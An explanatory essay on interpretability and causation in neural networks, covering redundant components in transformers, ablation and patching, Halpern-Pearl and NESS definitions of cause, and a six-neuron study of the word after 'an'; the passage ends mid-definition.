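# Outputs that rest on many weak network components: causation, credit and explanation when no single part is needed

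## How an output can rest on many small contributions

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps, using settings adjusted by training on examples. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these networks produce their outputs, often want to identify the parts responsible for a particular result, such as a language model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Sometimes a handful of parts account for the answer. In many other cases, the answer comes from many small contributions added together, and removing any one of them would not change it, just as a candidate who wins by a landslide would have won without any one voter. Researchers therefore can't identify these contributions by removing one part at a time and checking whether the answer changes, which is the most natural way to look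 for causes.

### A running sum and a margin

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can alter separately. The two main kinds in each layer are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and neurons, which are grouped into blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and work on one token's vector at a time.

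*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these components as all adding their outputs to one shared vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream without replacing what is already there, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The heads within a layer also add independently of one another. Programmers usually write an attention layer as one large matrix multiplication over all its heads, which hides this independence, but this is mathematically equivalent to giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding up the products.

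After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, its choice between two candidates depends on the difference between their logits. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) shows that this difference equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because taking the log of softmax subtracts the same term from every logit, and that term cancels. The difference is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm. A difference of 2 nats makes the first token about seven times as probable as the second.

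Because the stream is a sum, the margin is one too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write it as

margin = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

where e is the token's starting vector, aᵢ the output of head i, mₗ the output of the MLP in layer l, w the direction that separates the two candidate words, and ρ a scale factor from a final normalising step. Each component therefore has a number of its own, its direct contribution, and the numbers add up to the margin. When Gao and Gao did the sum on real prompts in Qwen3-4B, an open language model, it agreed with the model's own margin to within 0.045 nats on average.

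### Eleven components and a bias

Suppose, as a toy example, that eleven components each add 1 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and that a fixed bias subtracts 5.5. The margin is then 11 − 5.5 = 5.5, so "Rome" has the higher logit. The table shows the effect of removing some of the components, assuming these two words are the only possible outputs.

| Components removed | Logit difference | Winning word | Probability of "Rome" | KL divergence from the intact output |
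|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | Rome | 99.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | Rome | 98.9% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Rome | 62.2% | 0.45 |
| 6 | −0.5 | Paris | 37.8% | 0.95 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of the logarithm of each word's old probability divided by its new one, weighted by the old probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical. In a real model, it covers the whole vocabulary, while the logit difference covers only two chosen words.

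A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have occurred. No single component here is a but-for cause of "Rome", but any six together are, because removing six flips the answer. There are 462 ways to choose six components out of eleven, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

Whether a single component appears to have an effect depends on the measure. Removing one component doesn't change the winning word, but it lowers the logit difference by exactly 1, however many others have already been removed. The first removal lowers the probability by less than one percentage point and the sixth lowers it by 24, although the components are identical. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a yes-or-no measure can make real contributors look irrelevant, or can give all the credit to whichever one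 pushed the total over the threshold. They trust the logit difference most because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it, while its effect on a probability varies with everything else in the sum.

Gao and Gao's own case looks much like the toy. They gave the model a dozen example sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", then asked it to label a new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers pick up the matching labels. No head in the model directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so the margin of 1.3 nats must come from at least seven heads. Removing the most important of these label-reading heads lowered the margin by 0.09 nats. Removing twenty of them together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers did not lower it. The real network is messier, though, because another two dozen heads push against whichever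 label came last in the prompt, and removing those raised the margin by 1.39 nats.

The sum describes a finished computation exactly, but it does not predict what will happen if someone interferes. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that changing one layer's output changes the input to every later layer, and the later layers respond non-linearly. Gao and Gao expected from their arithmetic that removing the seven largest direct contributors in the last layers would reduce a margin of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured drop was 0.16, with an error range that included zero.

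### Interventions on a network

To learn what a component does, researchers have to intervene on it. In an ablation, they replace its activity with zero, an average or some other uninformative value and see what changes. In activation patching, they replace its activity on one input with its activity on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the Colosseum prompt to explain the advantage of patching. An ablation may disturb anything the component contributes to, including information that the text is in English or that the sentence is about a location. A patch from "The Louvre is in" leaves that information in place and changes only the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" points to components that deal with the landmark.

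Neurons can appear to matter when they are set to zero but not when they are given their values from other inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons that mattered when a small model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin by 27%. Giving them the values they took on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The model relied on their steady output, but Yavuz found no sign that they held information specific to Paris.

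Patching can also run in two directions, and the choice matters when components are redundant. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish "noising", which puts activity from an altered prompt into a normal run to test whether a component is necessary, from "denoising", which puts normal activity into an altered run to test whether a component is enough to restore the answer. If either of two components is enough, noising each in turn finds neither, while denoising each in turn finds both. If the answer requires both, the results are reversed. In the eleven-component example, neither test finds any component if we look only at which word wins. Turning on one component when all the others are off raises the margin from −5.5 to −4.5, and the answer is still "Paris".

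These experiments have a clear meaning because a network is a structural causal model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define such a model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. In a network, the variables are the activities of its components and the mechanisms are the functions it learned in training. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Missing data therefore doesn't explain what is puzzling about redundant causes in a network. However, Halpern and Pearl stress in *Causes and Explanations* that a verdict about causes is relative to a model, and that the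 investigator has to choose which variables the model includes. In a network, a variable could be a single head or a group of ninety heads.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew that the but-for test had a weakness long before anyone applied the test to a neural network. Collins introduces the test in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* with a stock example in which Suzy throws a rock at a bottle. Her throw seems to count as a cause because the bottle would not have shattered without it. But if Billy also throws a rock, and both rocks hit at the same instant with enough force to shatter the bottle on their own, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. This is called overdetermination, which means that an outcome has more causes at work than it needs.

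Preemption looks similar but has a different structure. Suppose the mains power the lights in a hospital ward while a generator stands by, ready to start if they fail. The lights do not depend on the mains in the but-for sense, since the generator would have kept them on, even though the mains supplied all the power. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats the two patterns as the standard ways in which a simple but-for test fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis revised his 1973 theory, the best-known attempt to analyze causation in terms of counterfactuals, because of doubts over preemption. Later authors, including Andreas and Guenther (2022), have proposed formal definitions of an actual cause that are meant to handle both patterns.

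The eleven components are a case of overdetermination, since all of them contribute and none is a backup. Unlike the rocks, though, none of them would be enough by itself. Networks also have a counterpart to preemption in backup heads, which contribute little until someone ablates the head that normally does the job.

### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, used these old puzzles to criticise interpretability methods. Many of those methods test components one at a time and keep the ones whose removal changes the output. Suppose that either of two neurons can drive a third close to its maximum activation. Removing just one barely lowers the third's activation, so the search discards both, and the diagram of the mechanism leaves out the neurons that produced the behaviour. Mueller worries that such errors are systematic. If networks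 store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time searches will keep missing those kinds.

Mueller holds that in cases of preemption, a search would find the active component and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect one would hide the active component too. Known backups do seem to be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, which leaves an effect large enough to detect.

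One could object to Mueller that effects in networks come in degrees, so even a redundant component should have some effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually then apply a cutoff and call everything above it a cause. In the toy example, the choice of cutoff determines whether "Rome" has any causes. Each component supplies 1 out of a margin of 5.5, or about 18%, so all eleven count as causes if the cutoff is 15% of the margin, and none do if it is 20%.

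So a component may have contributed to an output even if removing it alone has no measurable effect. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens. Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several causes in a network produce one effect, their contributions will often add, in which case each has a measurable effect. Gao and Gao's heads fit that description, since removing twenty of them together worsened performance by 0.74 nats, no more than one would expect from adding up small individual effects. Testing every combination of components is infeasible in a large network. Mueller suggests greedy searches that build up a set step by step, and experiments that switch components on as well as off.

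Some later results come closer to true redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with an unusual, logic-based design. It reports that removing a single unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, while removing a block of units did more damage than the effects of removing them one at a time would suggest.

Yavuz kept the group of neurons small enough to test every combination. The models were given two-step questions, including one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba", the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching twelve neurons with their activity from the simpler question about the main character made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In Qwen3-1.7B, the full group flipped the answer to ten questions, and for eight of these the smallest subset that flipped it had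 four or more neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

The separate subsets resemble blocs of voters in a close election. The original answer could not survive the loss of either one, whereas a bottle hit by two rocks would still break if one missed. Yavuz found such pairs for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 and only 4 of 13 with a higher one. The toy example behaves the same way. At a margin of 5.5, flipping the answer takes six components, and eleven are too few for two separate groups of that size. At a margin of 3.5 it takes only four, which leaves room for two groups. The comparison is loose, because patching also raised the score of "Simba" directly, and Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data. Still, the sum of the single-neuron effects,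 scaled down somewhat, predicted most of the subsets' effects.

In the eleven-component example, an investigator could know every contribution and run every possible intervention, and still not find one component that made the difference. Listing all eleven includes five more than the answer needed, and any list of six is only one of 462 equally good lists. What can explain an output when no single part of the network was necessary for it?

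## The unanimous vote and the firing squad

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, uses an election to show what the but-for test leaves out. All eleven voters choose Mr. B over Mr. G, though six votes would have been enough. If any one voter had chosen Mr. G, Mr. B would still have won 10–1, so no voter is a but-for cause of the victory. The election has the same structure as the eleven-component network. Chockler and Halpern remark that people sometimes call the cause of such a result "diffuse". But Mr. B plainly won because of how people voted, and we would like to know which votes caused his victory.

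### Every voter, or every six voters

Halpern and Pearl's definitions, beginning with *Causes and Explanations*, are the best-known replacements for the but-for test. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls them by far the most influential accounts of causation. They define an actual cause, meaning a cause of a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Something can be an actual cause even if the outcome depends on it only after something else has changed. Voter 1 makes no difference at 11–0, but if five of the others had voted for Mr. G, the result would have been 6–5 and voter 1 could have reversed it.

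In symbols, let X = x be the candidate cause, with x its actual value, and let φ be the outcome. The notation [X ← x′] means that someone sets X to x′ from outside. In the original definition, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and φ both actually happened.
- The variables in the model divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ and w such that (a) φ is false under [X ← x′, W ← w], and (b) φ is true under [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the values those variables actually had.
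- X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) models the election with twelve variables, one for each voter and one for the winner. The test for voter 1 takes W to be voters 2 to 6 and switches them all to Mr. G. If voter 1 switches too, Mr. B loses 5–6, which satisfies (a). If voter 1 stays with Mr. B, he wins 6–5, and resetting any of the remaining voters to their actual choices changes nothing, which satisfies (b). The same argument works for every voter, so all eleven are causes. An experimenter could run this test on the toy network by ablating five components and then checking whether ablating a sixth changes the winning word.

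Clause (b) doesn't change the result in the election, but it is needed for preemption. Suppose Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and Billy's arrives too late. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, so clause (a) alone would make his throw a cause. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and Billy's rock did not. If we remove Suzy's throw but keep that fact fixed, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so clause (b) fails and his throw is not a cause.

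The freedom to imagine other people behaving differently led to a series of counterexamples. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, removes most of that freedom. The modified middle condition requires that there be a set of variables W, with actual values w, and a value x′ such that φ is false under [X ← x′, W ← w]. We may hold other variables at their actual values but may no longer change them. Suzy's throw still meets this condition because, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

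No single voter passes this version of the test, because if one switches and the other ten keep their actual votes, Mr. B still wins 10–1. A set of six voters passes because Mr. B loses if all six switch, and it is minimal because five switches would not be enough. Each of the 462 possible sets of six is therefore a cause. Each voter belongs to 252 of these sets and is only what Halpern calls part of a cause. The set of all eleven voters is not a cause, because it has five more members than necessary.

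The two definitions disagree less than they seem to. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original one, and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often these parts. In a 6–5 vote the definitions agree completely, since each of the six winning votes is a but-for cause. In an 11–0 vote they agree about which voters are involved but differ on whether to call each voter a cause or each group of six.

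### Responsibility in degrees

Under the original definition, a voter in a landslide and a voter in a one-vote victory are both causes. Chockler and Halpern distinguish them by degree of responsibility, defined as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the given factor. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. At 11–0, five others must switch before a given vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree is 1/501. At 6–5, nobody else has to switch, so each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

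These numbers add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of the credit. Chockler and Halpern also point to a principle of American tort law under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle together and either would have broken it, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but Ned may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

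The size of a contribution can also be a poor guide to its degree. Suppose there are only two voters, one with 8 votes and the other with 3, and both support Mr. B. The count is again 11–0. If the voter with 8 switches, Mr. B loses, so that voter has degree 1. If the voter with 3 switches, Mr. B still wins 8–3. Switching the larger voter first doesn't make the smaller one decisive, because Mr. B then loses whatever the smaller one does. The voter with 3 therefore has degree 0 and is not a cause, despite supplying more than a quarter of the votes. Voting-power indices, which average a voter's influence over many possible coalitions, also give such a voter zero.

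Two components that added 8 and 3 to a logit difference, against a bias of −5.5, would give the same result. Ablating the smaller one would noticeably lower the margin, from 5.5 to 2.5, but removing it would never change which word wins, whatever else was ablated. So a component can affect the margin without being a cause of the answer. Each of the eleven equal components can be a cause of the answer even though none of them is necessary for it.

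Engineers who verify hardware designs have run into the same problem. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a standard check that changes one element of a design at a time to see whether the design still meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires that every request eventually receive a grant, and the system answers one request with three grants. Deleting any one grant leaves the specification satisfied, so the check misses all three. Each grant has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, which Chockler and Halpern interpret as a measure of fault tolerance, since the system can survive two simultaneous failures. According to Chockler, computing exact degrees is intractable for all but very small systems, but searching only for causes above a chosen degree is manageable.

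### Two firing squads

Suppose that ten marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and that each fires a bullet that would have killed him on its own. No shot is a but-for cause of the death, just as no vote was a but-for cause of Mr. B's victory. But each shot is by itself a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that secures the outcome and from which nothing can be dropped, so there are ten of these sets. A minimal cut set is a set whose joint removal changes the outcome and from which nothing can be dropped. The only one here contains all ten shots. Each shot is a cause with degree 1/10 under the original definition, while the whole volley is the only cause under the modified definition.

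Chockler and Halpern discuss a different squad, an example they owe to the philosopher Tim Williamson. One of the ten marksmen has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullets is a but-for cause of the death and has degree of responsibility 1, while the other nine have degree 0. This case involves no redundancy, although all ten marksmen are uncertain whose shot was real.

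To capture that uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. It is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting:

blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

A marksman who thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets has a blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds blanks has responsibility 1 but blame 0. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal settings, the relevant beliefs may be the ones the agent should have had. A doctor who kills a patient with a drug could have a great deal of blame relative to what he ought to have checked, even if he has none relative to what he knew.

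The table compares the two squads with the two elections.

| Case | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal cut sets | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 462 sets of six | 462 sets of six | 1/6 each |
| 6–5 vote | one set of six | six sets of one | 1 for each winning vote |
| Ten live bullets | ten sets of one | one set of ten | 1/10 each |
| One live bullet | one set of one | one set of one | 1 for one marksman, 0 for nine |

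If n equal contributions are present and the outcome requires q of them, the minimal sufficient sets have q members and the minimal cut sets have n − q + 1. The degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of a minimal cut set. In the unanimous vote, both kinds of set have six members, but only because eleven voters decide by majority. The squad with ten live bullets is at one extreme, since any one bullet is enough and preventing the outcome means removing all ten. The 6–5 vote is at the other extreme, since the outcome requires all six majority votes and removing any one prevents it. Researchers switch components on to look for sufficient sets and switch them off to look for cut sets, and in most systems there is no reason to expect the two kinds of set to be the same size.

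Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10 both when all ten know that every rifle is loaded and when only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, so it does not distinguish the two squads. Averages over many inputs can hide the same difference in a network. A component with an average score of 1/10 may do a tenth of the work on every input, or all of the work on one input in ten.

### Individuals or the group

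When all ten bullets are live, one view is that each marksman caused the prisoner's death, and another is that only the squad as a whole did. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, calls the first view individualism and the second collectivism. A simple but-for theory leads to collectivism, since the prisoner would still have died if any one marksman had not fired. A theory on which a cause is whatever guarantees its effect under the laws of nature leads to individualism. Mackie and Lewis found the intuitions unclear and chose collectivism for theoretical reasons.

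Schaffer defends individualism, mostly with an example of two vandals whose rocks shatter a window together. Each throw does what we expect a cause to do. Someone who knows about one rock can predict that the window will break, and can explain the breakage by mentioning that rock. Throwing the rock harder would have made the window shatter more forcefully. A court would not accept "I didn't do it" from either vandal. A complete physical process also leads from each hand to the window, and most theories now use such a process to tell a preempting cause from its idle backup. If neither rock caused anything, it is hard to see where the pair got the power to break the window. Even if each rock caused only part of the shattering, Schaffer thinks it still counts as a cause of the shattering.

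Schaffer's last argument concerns language. People tend to think of nine causes when they hear about nine riflemen, but of one cause when they hear about one firing squad. Schaffer thinks an individualist can explain this, because people often single out one cause in conversation and ignore the rest. We might name the squad and leave out the shots for the same reason we leave out the gunpowder. He sees no similar way for a collectivist to explain why people ever think of the riflemen as separate causes.

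The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that a cause must raise the probability of its effect. Neither rock does so when the other is already certain to break the window, so under this requirement neither is a cause. Schaffer replies that preemption refutes the requirement. A weak thrower who acts first, and so stops a strong one from throwing, may lower the chance that the window breaks and still break it. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, holds that there may be no fact of the matter about whether one thing caused another, and applies this view to overdetermination.

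Schaffer's arguments are strongest where each contribution would have been enough alone, as in the firing squad, and they are weaker for the vote. Knowing that one person voted for Mr. B is not enough to predict that he will win, and it does little to explain why he did. The argument about powers holds up better, because eleven votes get their power to elect someone from what each adds to the count, and the same is true of components that each add 1 to a logit difference. But part of Schaffer's case for calling a rock's contribution significant is that the rock could have broken the window unaided, and neither a single vote nor a weak component could produce its outcome unaided.

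The vote is a problem for collectivism too, because someone who credits a group has to say which group. In the squad with ten live bullets, "the group" can only mean all ten marksmen, but in the election it could mean all eleven voters or any of the 462 groups of six that the modified definition picks out.

### Disputed votes

Political theorists disagree about the same question because it bears on whether voting has any point. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) compares the standard economic view, on which a vote is a cause only if it is pivotal, with two alternatives. Alvin Goldman counts a vote as a contributory cause if it belongs to any minimal sufficient set, an idea close to the legal NESS test. That makes every winning vote a cause, even in a landslide. Richard Tuck counts only the votes in the set that actually settled the election. If our eleven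 voters call out their choices in order, only the first six votes are causes on Tuck's view, because they elect Mr. B before the last five are cast.

Tuck treats overdetermination as preemption. Goldman objects that many elections have rules that make the order of the votes irrelevant. The US Senate, for example, completes a roll call even when the result is already clear, and officially registers the votes only at the end. A transformer is similar because it picks the next word only after the last layer. However, a later layer may adjust its contribution in response to what earlier layers have added.

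The verdict also depends on what a voter would have done instead. Suppose the only alternative to voting for Mr. B is staying at home, rather than voting for Mr. G as before, and the candidate with more votes wins. A single vote would then be enough to elect Mr. B, so ten people would have to stay at home before the eleventh vote mattered. Each voter's degree of responsibility falls from 1/6 to 1/11, and the election has the same structure as the squad with ten live bullets. Researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether to set a component to zero or to patch in activity that favours a rival word.

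Voting examples have also served as evidence against Halpern and Pearl's definitions. Glymour and colleagues published some in 2010, and Livengood added others in *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (2013). The original definition can give odd verdicts in a three-way race. Suppose Ann gets 17 votes, Ben 2 and Cara none. If eight of Ann's supporters had chosen Cara instead, Ann would have led Cara 9–8, and one of Ben's supporters could have made it a tie by switching to Cara. Under the original definition, that person's actual vote for Ben is therefore a cause of Ann's victory.

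The modified definition avoids this result. To stop Ann from winning, at least eight of her supporters must switch, whatever Ben's two supporters do, and eight are enough if they all switch to Ben. Ben's supporters are never needed, so the minimality condition excludes them.

Halpern had earlier given a more general reply in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014). He argues that the troublesome examples fit two different stories of how the outcome came about, and that people's intuitions change with the story. Adding variables for the mechanism separates the stories, as variables for whose rock hits the bottle do in the Suzy and Billy example, and the definition then gives the expected answer for each. The worry is that one could defend any definition by adding variables until it gives the right answer. Halpern shows that without restrictions, added variables can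 switch the same event between cause and non-cause indefinitely. If the additions respect assumptions about what normally happens, they can turn a cause into a non-cause but not back again.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* agrees with Glymour and colleagues that fitting definitions to examples will never settle which definition of causation is right, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, and settles for showing that his is useful. His reply may work better for networks than for stories, because a researcher who suspects that a network has an intermediate mechanism can measure it, while a description of an election may leave out how the officials counted the votes.

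### Votes as grounds

Berker (2025), in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, questions the assumption behind this debate that votes cause the result. On Berker's view, they ground it. One fact grounds another when it makes the other true without causing it. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, though no physical influence had to reach her. If four of the five people in a room are right-handed, that makes it true that most of them are. Berker thinks votes make up a majority in the same way.

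If this is correct, the but-for test was never the right test. My being in a room makes it true that someone is there, even if you are there too, so it would have been true without me. Berker considers a committee that passes a measure by 4–1. Any three of the four yes votes fully ground the fact that at least three members voted yes. There are four such trios, and each yes voter belongs to three of them. In the 11–0 election, the corresponding groups are the 462 possible sets of six votes.

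Berker also denies that responsibility shrinks as supporters join. If you join me in the room, I do not become only half responsible for someone being there. This conflicts with Chockler and Halpern's claim that a voter is less responsible at 11–0 than at 6–5. Even if Berker is right, the 1/6 they assign to each voter at 11–0 is still informative, because it reflects the fact that the result could survive five defections. Berker even denies that any vote is decisive in a 3–2 decision, since each of the three yes votes needed the other two.

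Part of a network fits this picture. The eleven contributions add up to the margin for "Rome" by arithmetic, but how each component came to contribute 1 is a causal question. Calling the contributions grounds does not reduce the number of sets of six. In Berker's account, however, the individual votes ground the fact that at least six people voted for Mr. B, and that fact grounds his victory. It is much shorter to state than a list of voters, and it doesn't name any of them.

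## Six neurons that shape the word after 'an': the NESS test

Researchers have to find the neurons behind a language model's answer themselves. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, searched for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. One group has only six neurons, few enough to test every combination, so we can apply a legal test for overdetermined causes to a real network.

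### Finding neurons that work together

The search began with ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues took the model's most likely next token and gave every MLP neuron a score at the final position:

score = |activation × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of that token changes as the neuron's activation changes, so the product estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, however small the scores were. A redundant neuron could therefore be kept even if removing it would change almost nothing. This helps with the problem Mueller raised about searches that keep only components with large individual effects.

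Next, Shilov and colleagues linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities, groups of neurons with many strong links between them. They ran it at six levels of fineness and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared in the lists for more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

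Neurons can appear together without doing anything together, so the team then ran causal tests on another ten million prompts. A community passed on a prompt if it met three conditions within the same set of layers:

- Setting the community's neurons to zero changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, changed it by at most 0.2.
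- Setting the community and those other neurons to zero together changed it by at least 0.7.

The third condition excludes layers the model does not need for the prompt, because any community in them would meet the second condition.

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed in at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single community to pass across at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. To see how much of this could be chance, they shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%, so it matters which neurons are grouped together. The shuffled communities did better than one might expect, perhaps because some still contained one very influential neuron. Communities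 built from the most active neurons, ignoring the gradient, did no better than shuffled ones.

A community accounts only for what certain MLP layers add, while the attention heads and the other layers run as usual, so the 10.3% is not the share of predictions that these groups fully explain. It is not an upper limit either, because the search could miss neurons that work together across several tokens or belong to several groups. The search looked only at the final token and, at each level of fineness, put each neuron in a single community.

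### Every combination of six neurons

The word after "an" has to begin with a vowel sound. One community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues then collected 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them, and studied six of the community's neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The label L14:11888 refers to neuron 11888 in layer 14.

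Removing all six produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons it was "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". When the team kept only these six and four always-on neurons, switching off the other 86,006 MLP neurons in the same layers, the median KL was only 0.053. On some prompts the six hardly mattered. After "to give you an", for example, the model can predict "example" without them because the phrase is so common.

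Shilov and colleagues chose 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers switched off, except for the four always-on ones, and measured the average KL for all 64 on/off combinations of the six neurons. The table shows the main results and a rough estimate of how much probability stays on words that begin with a vowel.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL | Probability left on vowel-initial words (rough estimate) |
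|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 94% |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 | 93–94% |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 | 93% |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 | 82% |
| All but L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 | 52% |
| L14:11888 only | 0.68 | 51% |
| All but L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 | 11% |
| None | 4.56 | 1% |

L14:11888 has a larger effect on its own than any of the other neurons, but the group works almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

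The comparison with voting holds up fairly well. The estimates in the last column assume that the intact model puts nearly all its probability on vowel-initial words, and that removing neurons only moves probability from those words to others. If vowel-initial words keep a share p, the KL is −ln p. We can treat the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a margin to which each neuron adds. With none of the six, the margin is about −4.5. L14:11888 alone brings it to roughly zero, so it adds about 4.6. The same comparison for the other rows gives about 3.9 for L5:3846, 2.2 for L12:14182 and 2.5 for the remaining three together.

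These contributions also predict a row that we did not use to estimate them. L14:11888 and L5:3846 together should produce a margin of about 4, which corresponds to a KL of 0.02. The measured KL is 0.07, but 0.06 of that is present even when all six neurons are on. The calculation is crude because it treats an average over 100 prompts as a single prompt. Still, it shows that the neurons could be this redundant without any of them compensating for the loss of another. Removing one reduces the margin, but KL barely changes while the margin is large.

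### The NESS test

Courts have long dealt with causes like these. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (New York, 1904), twenty-six mill owners had released sewage into a creek, and the stench ruined the property of someone downstream. No single owner had released enough to do this, and the harm would almost certainly have occurred even if any one of them had released nothing. The court held that the owners had caused the injury together, though none had caused it individually.

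The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", supports the second half of this verdict. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) states that a condition contributed to a result if and only if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without that condition. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had proposed the basic idea in 1959, but they apparently assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the result or sufficient independently of its competitors. Wright dropped that assumption, so the test could cover contributions as small as those of the mill owners.

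*Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) illustrates the test with an example about seven polluters, summarised in Wikisum's *Wright*, a set of graduate students' reading notes. Each polluter releases one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to cause the injury. Each can truthfully say that the injury would have occurred without their unit, and that their unit alone could not have caused it. But any five units form a sufficient set, and each unit in the set is necessary for it to be sufficient, so all seven polluters are causes. There are 21 sets of five, and each polluter belongs to 15 of them.

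Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates the test into the language of structural causal models. A set of variables with particular values is sufficient for an effect E = e if the mechanism for E produces e whatever values the other variables take. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there are other variables W, with values w, such that:

- C = c and W = w both actually hold.
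- Together, they are sufficient for E = e.
- W = w is not sufficient without C = c.

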